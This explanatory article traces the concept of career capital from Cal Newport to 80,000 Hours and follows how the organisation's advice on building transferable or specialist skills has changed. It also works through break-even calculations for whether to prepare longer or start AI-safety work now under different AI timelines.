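# Career capital: 80,000 Hours' concept and its role in AI-safety career advice

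## What career capital is and why 80,000 Hours tells people to build it

Career capital is anything a person builds up that puts them in a better position to make a difference or find a fulfilling career later. Skills are the largest part, but contacts, a good track record, a trustworthy character and some savings also count. Cal Newport, an American computer scientist who writes about work, popularized the term. Among people who want to do good with their careers, it has spread mainly through 80,000 Hours, a British nonprofit that gives free career advice.

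Benjamin Todd and the philosopher William MacAskill started 80,000 Hours in Oxford in 2011. The name refers to the number of hours in a career of 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. The organisation grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to help others most. Todd self-published its career guide in 2016, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *80,000 Hours*, and a large revision reached bookshops in May 2026.

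Much of 80,000 Hours' advice now concerns artificial intelligence (AI). In September 2026, the organization put AI-focused careers at the top of its list of career paths, including technical safety research, governance and policy, security, and advocacy. Jobs like these are called AI safety work because they aim to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, for instance by escaping human control. Career advice also depends on AI timelines, which are estimates of how soon AI will reach a given level, such as doing AI research by itself. Short timelines leave people fewer years to use the career capital they have built.

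### Newport's theory

Newport used the phrase "career capital" before the book that popularized it. Newport (2011), in *On Minecraft and the Launch of Project Remarkable*, told the story of Markus Persson, who began programming at eight, worked at a game company for about five years and then sold more than 2.5 million copies of Minecraft. Newport argued that people who love their work "start by getting good at something rare and valuable" and use that career capital to construct a career. But the example also troubled him, because many other skilled programmers had written independent games without anything like Persson's success, so skill seemed to be a prerequisite but not the whole explanation.

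In *So Good They Can't Ignore You* (2012), Newport used supply and demand to argue for the idea. The traits that make a job good, such as creativity, impact and control over how one works, are scarce, so employers and customers have no reason to give them to someone with nothing unusual to offer. Derek Sivers's notes on the book quote Newport as saying that "you need something rare and valuable to offer in return." Newport had written more bluntly a year earlier, in *The Career Craftsman Manifesto*, that "no one owes you a fulfilling job; you have to earn it."

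In an interview for a business school podcast, Chicago Booth's *So Good They Can't Ignore You*, Newport defined career capital as "the sum total of your rare and valuable skills" and explained how people build it. They pick a line of work that interests them, without worrying whether it is a calling. They practise at the edge of their ability and seek feedback. Once their employer would hate to lose them, they bargain for autonomy or more meaningful projects, and passion for the work follows from having those things.

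The theory can be harsh on people who want to change fields. The interviewer, Anita Brick, described a man with ten years in IT who wanted to become an equity analyst. Newport called this a bad move because the man would start at the bottom of a new field with no leverage. When Brick added that the man had joined an investment firm on the IT side, Newport approved, since he could use his existing skills there. Newport's book makes the same point with a wowho left advertising to open a yoga studio and lost years of career capital. Newport also distinguishes fields where success depends on one skill, such as television writing, from fields where an unusual combination of skills can be valuable. His example of the second kind is an environmental engineer who combined start-up experience with knowledge of carbon markets and ended up at a clean-technology investment firm.

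Newport's evidence is weaker than his reasoning. He relies partly on a survey in which employees who had been in a job longer were more likely to see it as a calling. A reviewer on the blog Scattered Thoughts pointed out that people who see a job as mere income or a stepping stone tend to leave, so those who remain after decades are a selected group. The survey is therefore not enough to support Newport's claim that mastery produces passion, though this objection doesn't undermine his bargaining argument.

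### What 80,000 Hours changed

The founders of 80,000 Hours "hadn't yet come up with the concept of career capital" when they started, Todd writes in *Which jobs put you in the best long-term position?*, the 2023 version of the guide's chapter on the subject. If they had, he says, he would probably have concluded that finance offered better career capital than starting a nonprofit. He thinks that conclusion would have been wrong, because he learned more, achieved more and met better people at 80,000 Hours.

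80,000 Hours' earliest clear use of the term is in *How to assess the impact of a career* (2013), from July of that year. *Reasoning behind our framework* dates the first version of the organisation's method for comparing careers to the same month. Its archive of posts tagged "career capital" goes back to November 2012, two months after Newport's book came out, though an editor could have added the tag later. In February 2013 the site reposted *The single number that best predicts professor tenure* (2013) from Newport's blog, with an introduction noting that his book argues against following one's passion "as we have".

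That first method had two parts. One was immediate impact over the next couple of years, which 80,000 Hours defined as a product:

Impact = contribution × effectiveness of the cause

The other part was career capital, a person's "general ability to take high impact opportunities in the future". The organisation gave several reasons for scoring it separately. People can't confidently predict what projects they will be working on more than three to five years ahead, so estimating the good those projects will do is close to guesswork. General ability is easier to judge. Most careers peak only after about 20 years. People also change their minds about which problem matters most, and capital keeps their options open. 80,000 Hours concluded that, for many effective altruists at the start of their careers, building capital was probably several times more important than immediate impact. The later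 page on its reasoning added that people keep their skills and reputation when they change employers, which is fairly easy to do.

Newport had already listed impact among several rewards of skill. 80,000 Hours made it the main goal, alongside a fulfilling career, which makes the choice of field much more important. Newport tells someone torn between banking and brand marketing to flip a coin, since either can become satisfying with enough skill. But under the 2013 formula, if the same work does ten times as much good in one cause as in another, someone who lands in the weaker cause by coin flip loses nine-tenths of their possible impact, however skilled they become.

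Newport and 80,000 Hours have stayed on friendly terms. The May 2026 chapter credits Newport's book with the term, and on Penguin Random House's page for *80,000 Hours*, Newport calls the new edition "among the most thoughtful and grounded I've seen."

### The five components

Newport's career capital consists of skills, but 80,000 Hours has always included more than that, and its list has grown. In 2013 it listed network, skills and "CV points", and suggested weighting them equally but putting network first if a reader had to choose. By March 2022 the EA Forum's *Career capital*, a reference page on effective altruism's main discussion site, listed skills, connections, credentials and runway. 80,000 Hours' 2023 guide added character. Its May 2026 chapter, *How to get good at something useful*, keeps all five, calls skills the most important, and gives readers questions about each to ask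 of any job they are considering.

Under skills and knowledge, the reader asks what the job would teach and how useful that would be, now and later. People learn most in jobs that push them to improve and where colleagues give them feedback. The 2023 version summarized this as "Where will I learn fastest?"

Connections are the people the reader would meet through a career option, such as future collaborators, mentors, supportive friends, influential people, or links into a new field. Many people find jobs through acquaintances, and contacts also help them get things done.

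Credentials are any proof of ability, not just formal qualifications. A programmer's published code or a writer's blog can serve as well as a degree. A role can provide credentials if what someone achieves in it would convince the people they want to work with next.

For character, 80,000 Hours asks whether the job would turn the reader "into a better version" of themselves. It tells readers to consider their would-be colleagues and the role's incentives, which it says shape honesty and judgement. Character is the one component of career capital that a successful job can plainly reduce, because a person may leave more skilled and better connected but less inclined to use any of it for others.

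Runway is how long someone could live comfortably with no income. The reader asks how much the job would let them save, given its salary and the style of living it encourages. Someone with £18,000 saved who spends £1,500 a month has a runway of 12 months. If a better-paid job leads them to spend £2,000 a month, the same savings last nine months. The 2023 guide recommended at least six months for financial security and 12 to 18 months for the freedom to make a major career change.

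### The evidence that investing in oneself pays

The May 2026 chapter opens with Kate, who joined a nonprofit straight out of university to make a difference. She soon found that she could advance only so far, returned to the corporate sector for several years, and thinks she would have been better off starting there. The 2023 version told a similar story about Chantelle, who burned out within months at a small nonprofit working on pandemics and left for graduate school. These cases show that joining a nonprofit too early can be a mistake, but not how common that mistake is, and Kate is only estimating how the other path would have gone.

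80,000 Hours uses earnings statistics to support its general claim that people become far more productive over decades. Fatih Guvenen and colleagues (2021) studied millions of American workers and found that average earnings rise by about 127% between the ages of 25 and 55, peaking around 50. That averages 2.8% a year, but growth is faster in the earlier years. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics followed a group of Americans from 1978 to 2022 and found that earnings grew by about 3.3% a year at ages 25 to 34, 1.9% at 35 to 44 and 0.1% at 45 to 54. Those rates compound to a rise of only 69% over the thirty years. The two sources differ on the size of the increase, but both show a typical worker's earnings rising substantially and then levelling off.

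Achievement follows a similar curve, though the curve varies widely between fields. The table gives the chapter's rough estimates, which rely on a 1988 review by the psychologist Dean Simonton.

| Kind of work | Typical age at the peak |
|---|---|
| Pure mathematics, theoretical physics and lyric poetry | About 30 |
| Chemistry and psychology | About 40 |
| Medicine, philosophy, history and fiction | About 50 |
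| Running a large company (mean age of S&P 500 chief executives) | 55 |
| The US presidency (mean age of first-term presidents) | 55 |

The last two rows record how old people are when they hold a post, rather than their output. That age depends on how boards and voters choose as well as on ability. Similar caution applies to the chapter's figure for the US Congress. Americans in their sixties are over four times as likely to hold a seat as those in their thirties, but some of the older members won their seats decades ago and kept them.

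Company founders are a better test, since nobody has to promote them. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2018) found that founders of software start-ups were 40 on average, and that a 50-year-old founder was about twice as likely as a 30-year-old to reach a successful sale or flotation. This is good evidence against the belief that young founders do best. But a particular 30-year-old wouldn't necessarily double their chances by waiting 20 years, because people who start companies at 50 are a selected group who may have had more money or better ideas all along.

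80,000 Hours draws its account of how people improve from the late Swedish psychologist K. Anders Ericsson, who studied expert performers for 30 years. Ericsson reported never finding a convincing case of extraordinary ability without "intense, extended practice", and world-class performance in established fields usually takes 10 to 30 years of it. Even Mozart trained from the age of three under his father, a famous music teacher. This evidence doesn't show that practice alone is enough. Brooke Macnamara and colleagues (2014) pooled many studies and found that deliberate practice explains little of the difference in performance in education and the professions. Ericsson replied that few people in those fields practise deliberately at all.

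If his reply is correct, the earnings curve doesn't show that years of service build capital by themselves. In Newport's chess example, players had ten years' experience and similar total hours, but the grandmasters had spent about three times as much of that time as the others on work that stretched them. 80,000 Hours also concedes that newcomers can reach the forefront faster in brand-new fields, where little expertise exists.

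### What the averages leave out

None of these figures shows which of two jobs would increase a person's output more. The 127% is an average over workers in every kind of job, most of whom had no plan to build career capital, so it shows only that growth is normal. Suppose one job would raise a 25-year-old's output to 2.27 times its present level by age 55, and another would raise it to 2.10 times. Almost all of the improvement would happen in either job, and output at 55 would be 8% higher in the first.

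The chapter comes closest to isolating the effect of a single investment in its figures on university. After adjusting for family background and school preparation, Christopher Tamborini and colleagues (2015) found that a bachelor's degree raises lifetime earnings by 43% for American men and 51% for women. The economist Bryan Caplan attributes a rise of roughly 30% to the final year of college and about 6% to each of the first three. On those numbers, a student who leaves after three years has had three-quarters of the teaching but gets little more than a third of the increase in earnings, so a large part of the increase would come from the certificate. For someone who wants to have an impact, a certificate is worth having if it helps them get a job they want, but it adds little once they have the job.

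Earnings are also an imperfect proxy for impact, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges. In a June 2022 EA Forum post, *Should young EAs really focus on career capital?*, Adekoya, Tan and Michael B. suggest that pay may rise as much because of social hierarchy and precedent as because of growing competence. Pay may also reflect the size of a person's contribution but not the effectiveness of the cause, which the 2013 formula includes, so someone's salary can double while their work still does no good.

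In the same post, Adekoya and colleagues also question the concept itself. Money works as capital because people can exchange it for almost anything, but career capital has no such common unit. A law degree, a friend in government and a year's savings create different opportunities, and none converts reliably into another. This becomes a practical problem when one job offers more capital and another more immediate impact, because nobody has a rate of exchange for comparing them. Adekoya and colleagues still think the idea is useful for making people plan, but they worry that young people will hear "gaining career capital is good" and take it for "a simple and catch-all answer to the complicated landscapes of professional life".

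If career capital is whatever puts a person in a better position later, then advice to build it can never be wrong, which is also why it can't settle a choice between two jobs. The advice helps with a decision only when someone names the work they hope to do and finds out what the people who hire for it look for. Adekoya and colleagues recommend roughly this when they advise people to consider the specific kinds of capital a job would provide and the specific opportunities each would open.

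## Which kind to build: transferable, specialist or simply useful skills

People who know what work they hope to do must still decide how narrowly to prepare for it. Transferable career capital is useful in many jobs and problems. Management experience is an example, since almost every organisation needs managers. Specialist career capital, such as research experience in machine learning, is useful in only a small range of jobs. Older texts call the two kinds "flexible" and "narrow". Since 2015, 80,000 Hours has changed its mind more than once about which kind to prefer, and people planned their careers around each version of its advice.

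### Flexible capital and the case for consulting

In his 2016 guide, Todd listed failing to build flexible career capital as one of two common early-career mistakes. He argued that the most important problems and the best openings might be quite different by the time readers reached their most productive years, so they needed capital that would fit many jobs. When his team asked leaders of effective nonprofits whether people should start out in the nonprofit sector, the leaders said that people usually advance faster in the corporate sector, where the training is better, and that they hired from there themselves.

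Management consulting, or advising organisations on how to perform better, seemed to fit this advice well. Beckstead (2015), in *Management consulting (for skill-building & earning to give)*, called it a promising path that keeps options open and pays well, but recommended it only for certain groups. These were people with strong academic records who were unsure of their long-term plans or had no high-impact job immediately available, and some people who wanted to "earn to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate part of the salary. 80,000 Hours put consulting and tech entrepreneurship at the top of its career ranking, and many readers seem to have remembered the ranking better than these conditions.

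### The turn to specialist capital

By the end of 2017, 80,000 Hours counted this among its own mistakes. Its *Annual review December 2017* said that engaged readers were choosing consulting, software engineering and tech entrepreneurship, although 80,000 Hours thought these were rarely the best early options for anyone focused on its top problems. It thought most people with that focus should enter a priority field directly, or perhaps go to graduate school. It argued that specialist capital in a top problem area is usually more useful there than flexible capital, so consulting is the better choice only for people who are very uncertain what to aim for. It added that jobs with high immediate impact often build good capital anyway, and that long preparation was less valuable in some priority fields because they needed people soon.

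The main argument depends on having picked the right problem. 80,000 Hours had grown more confident in its list of problems, but it still told people to keep some flexible capital as a back-up. Its example was a master's degree in machine learning. A student who takes one to test whether AI safety research suits them is still in a good position if it doesn't.

In *Before committing to management consulting, consider directly entering priority paths* (Todd, 2019), 80,000 Hours estimated at least a 65% chance that someone with an offer from a top consulting firm could find something better by searching more widely. The alternatives included research jobs at think tanks, work for members of Congress, graduate study in economics or machine learning, and promising start-ups.

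Todd then compared consulting with a job at a good nonprofit on each component of career capital. He chose nonprofits because people often think of them as the worst of these alternatives for building capital. Consulting was clearly better only for savings, and consultants often saved less than they had hoped because their colleagues spent freely. New consultants rarely manage anyone for some years, whereas junior nonprofit staff often manage volunteers or freelancers. Consultants also learn to improve large organisations, while most of the employers 80,000 Hours recommended had fewer than 50 staff. Much of what consultants learn is specific to their clients' industries, and people Todd knew had studied sewage companies and the IT systems of Japanese banks.

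Todd also offered some evidence from experience. Over seven years, 80,000 Hours had watched some people take prestigious corporate jobs and then return to direct-impact work. Most were not obviously ahead of people who had focused on impact the whole time, though he didn't claim they were behind. This evidence is thin because the organisation was judging people it had advised, without a matched comparison, and the group leaves out anyone who took a corporate job and never came back.

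Todd still thought consulting was a reasonable start for some people, including those heading for global health, where unusual specialist knowledge matters less. 80,000 Hours has since added a note to Beckstead's review, warning that the review makes the case for consulting sound stronger than it is for many people.

### What readers objected to

Richard Ngo, who works in AI safety, thought the movement was now pushing new graduates too hard towards its own organisations. In *The career and the community* (2019), he worried that talk of a "skill gap" would lead people to neglect networks and credentials. He gave the example of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank led by Jason Matheny, which excited him largely because Matheny's team had excellent contacts and credentials and understood American politics. These seemed to him as important as the team's skills.

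Ngo advised most effective altruists to spend their first few working years building capital, and saw many advantages in doing so outside the movement. Most of the best mentors work elsewhere, and people can take more risks in a job that isn't their main goal. A few might do so well that they stay and become senior executives at somewhere like the World Bank. He guessed that those who came back could often be more than ten times as valuable as when they graduated, but he had no data and said he was very uncertain.

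A member of 80,000 Hours' staff replied that networks and credentials matter as much as skills, but are most useful when relevant to the work. Matheny's were in national security, intelligence and technology policy. The same years in consulting or corporate law would have given him general prestige, but not what he needed to found CSET. The staff member suggested comparing two jobs by asking which would leave a person further ahead in a priority field in five to ten years.

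Ngo answered that he wasn't defending consulting, and that a job at a top think tank was a great first step. But few jobs are that good in both respects, and new graduates struggle to get them, so most people face a harder choice. He also thought the movement had fitted its advice too closely to whatever jobs looked important at the time. If it had given more weight to ordinary career advice five years earlier, it would have had more people in politics, which had since become a priority.

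Matheny's case partly supports both. His capital was specific to his sector and would have been worth much less in retail or publishing, but someone with his government contacts could use them on several problems. A person who wants transferable capital therefore needs to decide what it should transfer across. For example, consulting experience transfers well between companies, but that is of little use to someone who never plans to work for one.

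Other readers objected to the changes themselves. One pointed out that people who had made sacrifices for several years to follow the advice on consulting or start-ups would now learn that 80,000 Hours thought little of the result. The same reader doubted that anyone could build specialist capital to match the shortages of five or ten years ahead, because the organisation's own views had shifted so much over a similar period. A defender of the advice replied that 80,000 Hours was adjusting its view of the best option, so people who had followed earlier advice would still be close to it. For instance, if AI policy work in government became crowded, they could move to a think tank.

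The reader countered that someone might spend years preparing to run operations at an effective altruist organisation, only to find far more applicants than jobs. Their alternatives might be similar jobs at ineffective charities or ordinary businesses. The defender's reply depends on there being a close substitute for the first-choice job, which AI policy offers but operations may not.

80,000 Hours made matters worse by leaving the old advice online. For about a year, new readers could find a prominent guide chapter recommending flexible capital, while the contrary view was in the annual review. In *Our mistakes*, the organisation admitted that the old chapter had misrepresented its views, that the criticism was right, and that it should have added a warning a year earlier. It had drafted two major articles on career capital in 2018 but published neither, because Todd was short of writing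 time. At the time, it had hundreds of pages of old content and the equivalent of two full-time content staff, one of them working mostly on the podcast.

80,000 Hours also described a case in which its advice on a specialist path changed after people had started following it. In 2017 it encouraged people to aim for AI safety research. In early 2018 some leading figures in the field said that candidates should be able to get into one of the world's top three or so doctoral programmes in machine learning. 80,000 Hours chose the top ten as its own standard, without much confidence. Some of the people it had advised might therefore not have met the standard. Most were studying machine learning, which also prepares people for AI policy, engineering or earning to give, so they still had good alternatives.

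### The trade-off in numbers

As of September 2020, Todd, then chief executive of 80,000 Hours, was still "pretty unsure" whether people should generally prefer specialist or transferable capital. He said so in *Benjamin Todd on varieties of longtermism* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), a conversation with Arden Koehler, a researcher at the organisation, about what it might be getting wrong. The answer matters a great deal because it determines whether the advice is to enter a priority field or to become very good at something generally useful.

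Todd asked listeners to imagine looking back in 20 years. Today's priority may still be the most pressing problem, or a "cause X" that nobody recognises today may have overtaken it. Whether to specialise depends on how likely each outcome is, how much specialising helps if the priority stays the same, how much it hurts if the priority changes, and how much more pressing cause X is. If cause X is only slightly more pressing, being unable to switch hardly matters.

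Suppose, for illustration, that a specialist achieves 10 units of good working on today's priority and a generalist achieves 6. In cause X, the specialist achieves 3v and the generalist 6v, where v is how many times more pressing cause X is than today's priority. Each can stay in the old field or switch, and does whichever achieves more good. Let p be the chance that today's priority remains the top priority.

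If v is 2, the specialist would achieve only 6 by switching, so they stay and achieve 10 whatever happens. The generalist achieves 6 if the priority holds and 12 if it doesn't. Specialising wins when

10 > 6p + 12(1 − p)

which is true when p is more than 1 in 3. If v is 5, the specialist does better to switch and achieves 15, but the generalist achieves 30. Specialising now wins when

10p + 15(1 − p) > 6p + 30(1 − p)

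and that requires p to be above about 79%.

| How much more pressing cause X is (v) | Specialist's result if cause X arrives | Generalist's result if cause X arrives | Chance of today's priority holding that makes specialising better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10 (stays) | 9 (switches) | Any |
| 2 | 10 (stays) | 12 (switches) | Above 33% |
| 3 | 10 (stays) | 18 (switches) | Above 67% |
| 5 | 15 (switches) | 30 (switches) | Above 79% |
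| 10 | 30 (switches) | 60 (switches) | Above 88% |

Uncertainty about the future is not enough reason to avoid specialising. Someone who thinks today's top priority has only an even chance of remaining so should still specialise if they expect cause X to be twice as pressing, but not if they expect it to be three times as pressing.

Better back-up options also lower the threshold. If the specialist's skills carry over well enough to achieve 5v in cause X instead of 3v, the threshold at v = 5 falls from 79% to 56%. Todd said good back-up options were one reason 80,000 Hours hadn't worried more about recommending specialist paths.

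The organisation's own history offers a rough check on p. AI technical safety was its largest focus area in 2017, and AI careers still headed its list in September 2026, so by that ranking, no cause X has yet displaced AI safety for someone who specialised in it in 2017. This is only one case, and 80,000 Hours both makes the ranking and gives the advice. But someone who chose consulting in 2015 for its flexibility saw 80,000 Hours lower its estimate of that flexibility's value within two years. Building transferable capital is therefore also a bet on what future employers will want.

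Todd suggested that people who are unsure, or who will need both kinds, should get transferable capital first because they can still switch afterwards. He also thought that many of the highest-impact jobs eventually require specialist capital, and that having it brings large gains. He wanted people to think of transferable jobs more broadly than consulting, since a civil servant or a journalist can also work on many different problems over a career.

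He found specialising more attractive for a community as a whole, since 10,000 McKinsey consultants seemed less useful to him than 10,000 experts in different fields. On the illustrative figures, this argument works if many problems matter at once, because ten specialists, each in their own field, achieve 100 units, against 60 for ten generalists. If instead one of the ten fields turns out to be cause X and everyone moves into it, the specialists achieve 37v (one at 10v and nine at 3v) and the generalists 60v. In that case, the specialists achieve more only if the problem needs at least one person whose knowledge no number of generalists can replace, which is plausible for something like an engineered pandemic.

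### "Get good at something useful"

80,000 Hours' next guide, in 2023, put less emphasis on the choice between the two kinds and advised readers to "get good at something useful". They should choose valuable skills that suit them, then look for jobs where they can practise those skills. *What you should know about our updated career guide* explained that focusing on transferable capital could lead people to neglect experience needed for the most impactful jobs, such as studying synthetic biology. 80,000 Hours still considered transferability an advantage, all else being equal, but recommended making concrete back-up plans instead of relying on transferability in general.

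That improves on the earlier advice. A person can test "if I don't get a research job, I'll apply for these engineering jobs" by reading job advertisements and talking to employers, while "my skills are transferable" is hard to check. Adekoya and colleagues made a related argument in 2022, that the most general option is probably not the best for any specific path.

In February 2024, 80,000 Hours followed up with articles on eight sets of skills. *Our new series on building skills* shortened its advice to "build useful skills", which meant skills that the job market values as well as those that the most pressing problems specifically need. People with valued skills can bargain for a fulfilling job, which was Newport's original argument, and they also find it easier to make contacts and gain credentials. 80,000 Hours now thought too many readers were neglecting career capital in favour of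 immediate impact, whereas in 2017 its concern had been that readers were building the wrong kind.

80,000 Hours credited part of its focus on skills to a post on building "aptitudes" by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. By "aptitude", Karnofsky means a broad kind of work that a person could become very good at, such as building organisations, research or communication. He suggests choosing an aptitude to develop before committing to a particular job or problem. Someone who learns to run organisations well can later run one that works on pandemics or on AI, which gives them some protection if a more important problem ("cause X") is identified later. This advice is also more definite than "keep your options open", because people can find out within a year or two whether they are getting better at an aptitude.

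### Skills for a changing job market

The 2026 guide brought transferability back as one criterion among several. In *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?*, 80,000 Hours looks for skills that are useful in impactful jobs, quick to learn relative to their value, transferable, and likely to become more valuable because of AI. Learning quickly matters more when the job market changes quickly, and the guide gives eight years of medical school as an example of a risky investment.

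Around 2015, Todd and 80,000 Hours told many people to learn to code, and the number of American software developers then grew from about 1.35 million to 2.08 million by 2024. Todd now thinks it's much less clear whether people should learn coding. Coding was about as transferable as a technical skill could be, so even a skill that is useful to many employers can lose value with all of them at once.

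Automation can also raise the value of a skill. After cash machines arrived, the number of clerks in an average American bank branch fell from 21 to 13. But branches became cheaper to run and banks opened many more of them, so the total number of clerks rose for two decades. The clerks counted less money and talked to more customers. Online banking later reduced their numbers, and Todd admits it is hard to predict when automation will stop adding jobs and start removing them.

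80,000 Hours describes four kinds of skill that AI is likely to make more valuable, and advises people to look for skills that fit at least two:

- Skills that are hard to automate, for instance because the work is messy or takes a long time to show results.
- Skills needed to develop and deploy AI, such as directing AI systems or building data centres.
- Skills that produce things people would use much more of if they were cheaper. Healthcare qualifies, but filing tax returns doesn't, because people need to do it only once a year.
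- Specialised skills that other people can't learn quickly.

A bespoke tailor fits the first description but not the second, so tailoring may hold its value without gaining any. An electrician who specialises in data centres does better. Electricians' wages in Virginia, where companies are building many data centres, are 37% above the national average. Todd calls the choice of skills a moving target, and the examples of hard-to-automate work will go out of date faster than the four descriptions.

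There is some tension between wanting a skill that is quick to learn and wanting one that is scarce, since a skill that everyone can pick up in three months won't stay scarce. A skill can be both if it suits one person's particular strengths, or if the field is so new that hardly anyone has experience. AI governance, the study of how governments and others should respond to AI, is one such new field. Few people have worked in it for more than a couple of years, so newcomers can quickly catch up with the leading experts.

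80,000 Hours then lists transferable and specialist skills separately. The transferable skills that can become the focus of a career are leadership and management, running an organisation's operations, policy and politics, and communication. The main specialist skills are machine learning, AI governance, information security, AI hardware, and knowledge of an emerging power such as China. Todd expects almost everyone to agree with the transferable list, but says the specialist list depends on which problems a reader thinks matter. The trade-off from the podcast therefore remains, and a reader who doubts that AI is the most pressing problem has good reason to start with the transferable skills.

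### What replaced the prestigious employer

Half of Harvard's graduating class of 2024 reported that they would work in finance, tech or consulting. In *Which jobs best advance your career?*, 80,000 Hours accepts that people can learn a lot in such jobs, but thinks there are often faster routes to an impactful career. It puts small, growing, high-performing organisations first among the alternatives. New employees there do whatever needs doing, see the results of their work sooner and don't have to wait for a senior colleague to retire to be promoted.

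80,000 Hours illustrates the claim about promotion with a hypothetical firm that has one manager for every five junior employees. Managers stay nine years, juniors stay three, and every promotion comes from within. If the firm isn't growing, about a third of a management post opens up for every five juniors during their three years, so each has roughly a 1 in 15 chance of promotion. If the firm doubles in size every three years, growth adds one more post, and 80,000 Hours adds another quarter of a post for the chance that the existing manager moves up. That makes about 1.58 openings in total for five juniors, or a nearly 1 in 3 chance each.

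The second figure is generous, because a firm that doubles also hires five more juniors. If they compete on equal terms, 1.58 openings among ten people give each about a 1 in 6 chance of promotion, still more than twice the chance in the static firm. But small firms can also fail. Suppose a start-up either doubles or collapses without promoting anyone. Joining it then offers a better chance of promotion than the static firm if the probability of doubling is above about 21% on 80,000 Hours' figure, or 42% if the newcomers compete. The advantage therefore depends on telling which small organisations will grow, and 80,000 Hours warns that many of them are dysfunctional. It adds that future employers will find an unknown name on a CV harder to judge, and that some people learn faster with the formal training and slower pace of a large organisation.

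80,000 Hours also recommends doing anything a person might excel at, even if it has no obvious connection to doing good. Romil Depala, a magician, was choosing between consulting and a chance at a national television show in India, and 80,000 Hours thought the magic was the more exciting option. He never sold the show, but he later helped create online channels with billions of views, and in the past year he has helped several nonprofits working on AI risk gain tens of thousands of extra views for their videos. 80,000 Hours selected this success story itself, and it adds that the less relevant the field, the bigger the success has to be before it is much use elsewhere.

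## Build first or start AI-safety work now

After choosing a skill, a person still has to decide how long to spend learning it before starting direct work. 80,000 Hours has written about this choice since 2014, when *Should you wait to make a difference?* compared a job at an effective charity with graduate school. AI makes the choice harder, because someone who prepares for too long may finish after other people have made the most important decisions. In 80,000 Hours' May 2026 guide, Todd writes that, as a rule of thumb, readers who think they have only five years left to make a difference roughly come out ahead if they can spend one year becoming 30% more productive for the next four.

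If a year of direct work at the person's current ability counts as one unit, starting now produces 5 units and preparing first produces 4 × 1.3 = 5.2.

### The break-even condition

Let T be the person's career horizon, meaning the years during which they expect their work on the problem still to matter. Let d be the years they spend preparing, and g the proportional gain in their output afterwards. Starting now produces T units, so preparing first is better when

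(T − d)(1 + g) > T, or equivalently g > d / (T − d)

The gain must exceed the years given up divided by the years left to use it.

| Preparation | Career horizon | Gain needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5 years | 5% |
| 1 year | 5 years | 25% |
| 2 years | 5 years | 67% |
| 5-year PhD | 10 years | 100% |
| 5-year PhD | 30 years | 20% |

To be worth the time, the same PhD has to double a person's output if they have ten years, but only has to raise it by a fifth if they have thirty. Todd's own examples are close to break-even. On another podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, he said that a year spent becoming 20% more productive would be worth it even with a five-year horizon. That falls slightly short, because the four remaining years at 1.2 times the output produce only 4.8 years' worth of work. The year is worth it only if the horizon is longer than six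 years.

Todd also explained on that podcast that the horizon depends on when someone can have the most impact, not on the time until artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. For someone focused on AI, the most important years are probably those just before and after AGI arrives, and if the change is slow there could be important work for 10 or 15 years afterwards. Todd therefore thinks everyone should plan over at least five or ten years. Retirement and choice of field can also set the horizon. Someone five years from retirement has five years whatever they think about AI, while someone working on global health might reasonably prepare for a decade, because good opportunities in that field disappear slowly.

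### What to compare the gain with

People also learn by doing direct work, so g has to be the gain over what that work would have taught them. Todd compares spending two years at a nonprofit with spending two years at Deloitte and then moving to the nonprofit. Starting at Deloitte makes sense only if it leads to a significantly more senior role at the nonprofit.

In its 2023 guide, 80,000 Hours asked a harder version of this question: should someone who could work as an AI safety engineer today do a PhD instead, in the hope of becoming a researcher? It suggested that a researcher might plausibly have twice the impact of an engineer. By the formula, doubling one's impact makes up for the five years spent on a PhD only if the horizon is longer than ten years. But if the engineer starts at one unit a year and becomes 50% more productive after five years on the job, they produce 5 + 7.5 = 12.5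 units over ten years. The researcher must then produce 2.5 units a year after the PhD, rather than 2, to catch up by the end of the ten years.

However, a doctoral student also produces research. If that research is worth half as much as the engineer's work, each year of study loses only half a year of output. The gain needed over a ten-year horizon then falls from 100% to 50%, if the engineer's productivity stays level. The output lost to a PhD therefore depends a good deal on whether the student can work on the problem during it.

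The guide's other example is college. Todd points out that graduates earn around 50% more than people who stopped at high school, and takes this as a sign that finishing a degree adds a lot of career capital. Over a five-year horizon, a student with one year left needs a 25% gain to justify finishing, so 50% is enough, but a student with two years left needs 67%.

But the 50% is the return to the whole degree, and a student near the end has already earned part of it. On Caplan's estimates, the final year adds about 30% and the year before it about 6%. Over a five-year horizon, the final year is still barely worth finishing, but the last two years together add only about 38%, well short of what would justify the time. A school-leaver with four years of study ahead would need a horizon of more than 12 years for a 50% gain to be worth it. So the example is a good argument against dropping out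 in the final year, but a weak one for starting a degree if the horizon really is five years.

### When the horizon is uncertain

Nobody knows their horizon, and whether to prepare first depends on how they handle that uncertainty. Suppose someone thinks horizons of 3, 8 and 30 years are equally likely and is considering a two-year detour. If they plan for 8 years, the detour must raise their yearly output by 33% to break even. If they average over all three horizons, it must raise it by only 17%, because starting now gives a total of 3 + 8 + 30 = 41 years of work, while preparing first leaves 1 + 6 + 28 = 35. The 30-year case has the most influence on this result because it supplies 28 of those 35 years.

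Now suppose that work in the shortest case counts ten times as much, because few people are working on the problem and the danger is greater. Starting now is worth 30 + 8 + 30 = 68, and preparing leaves 10 + 6 + 28 = 44. Preparing would then have to make later work 55% more valuable to match starting now. Two people with the same forecasts can therefore make opposite decisions if they disagree about how much more an early year is worth.

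In a 2026 post for the blog Multiplier, Trevor Levin gives the realistic example of a person considering a two-year master's in public policy, from January 2027 to December 2028, which would make them 40% more effective until the end of 2036. If they assume that AI will transform the world at the end of 2033, the options tie exactly, because they would achieve as much in five years with the degree as in seven without it.

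Levin then replaces the single date with a spread of years, each weighted by the share of important decisions about AI that people will make in it. He uses figures from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who puts 15% of the weight before 2029, 45% from 2029 to 2036 and the rest later. The student misses the first period and is more effective during the second. They need to be 33% more effective in the second period to make up for missing the first, so the degree is the better choice.

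Finally, Levin multiplies the value of work before 2029 by three, since fewer people are working on the problem now and it is easier to see which companies and politicians matter. The early years then account for about 44% of the total value and the years from 2029 to 2036 for about 43%, so the degree would need to make the student roughly twice as effective to justify the delay. Levin concludes that it's better to start work now with fewer skills. He is on leave from his own master's and probably won't go back.

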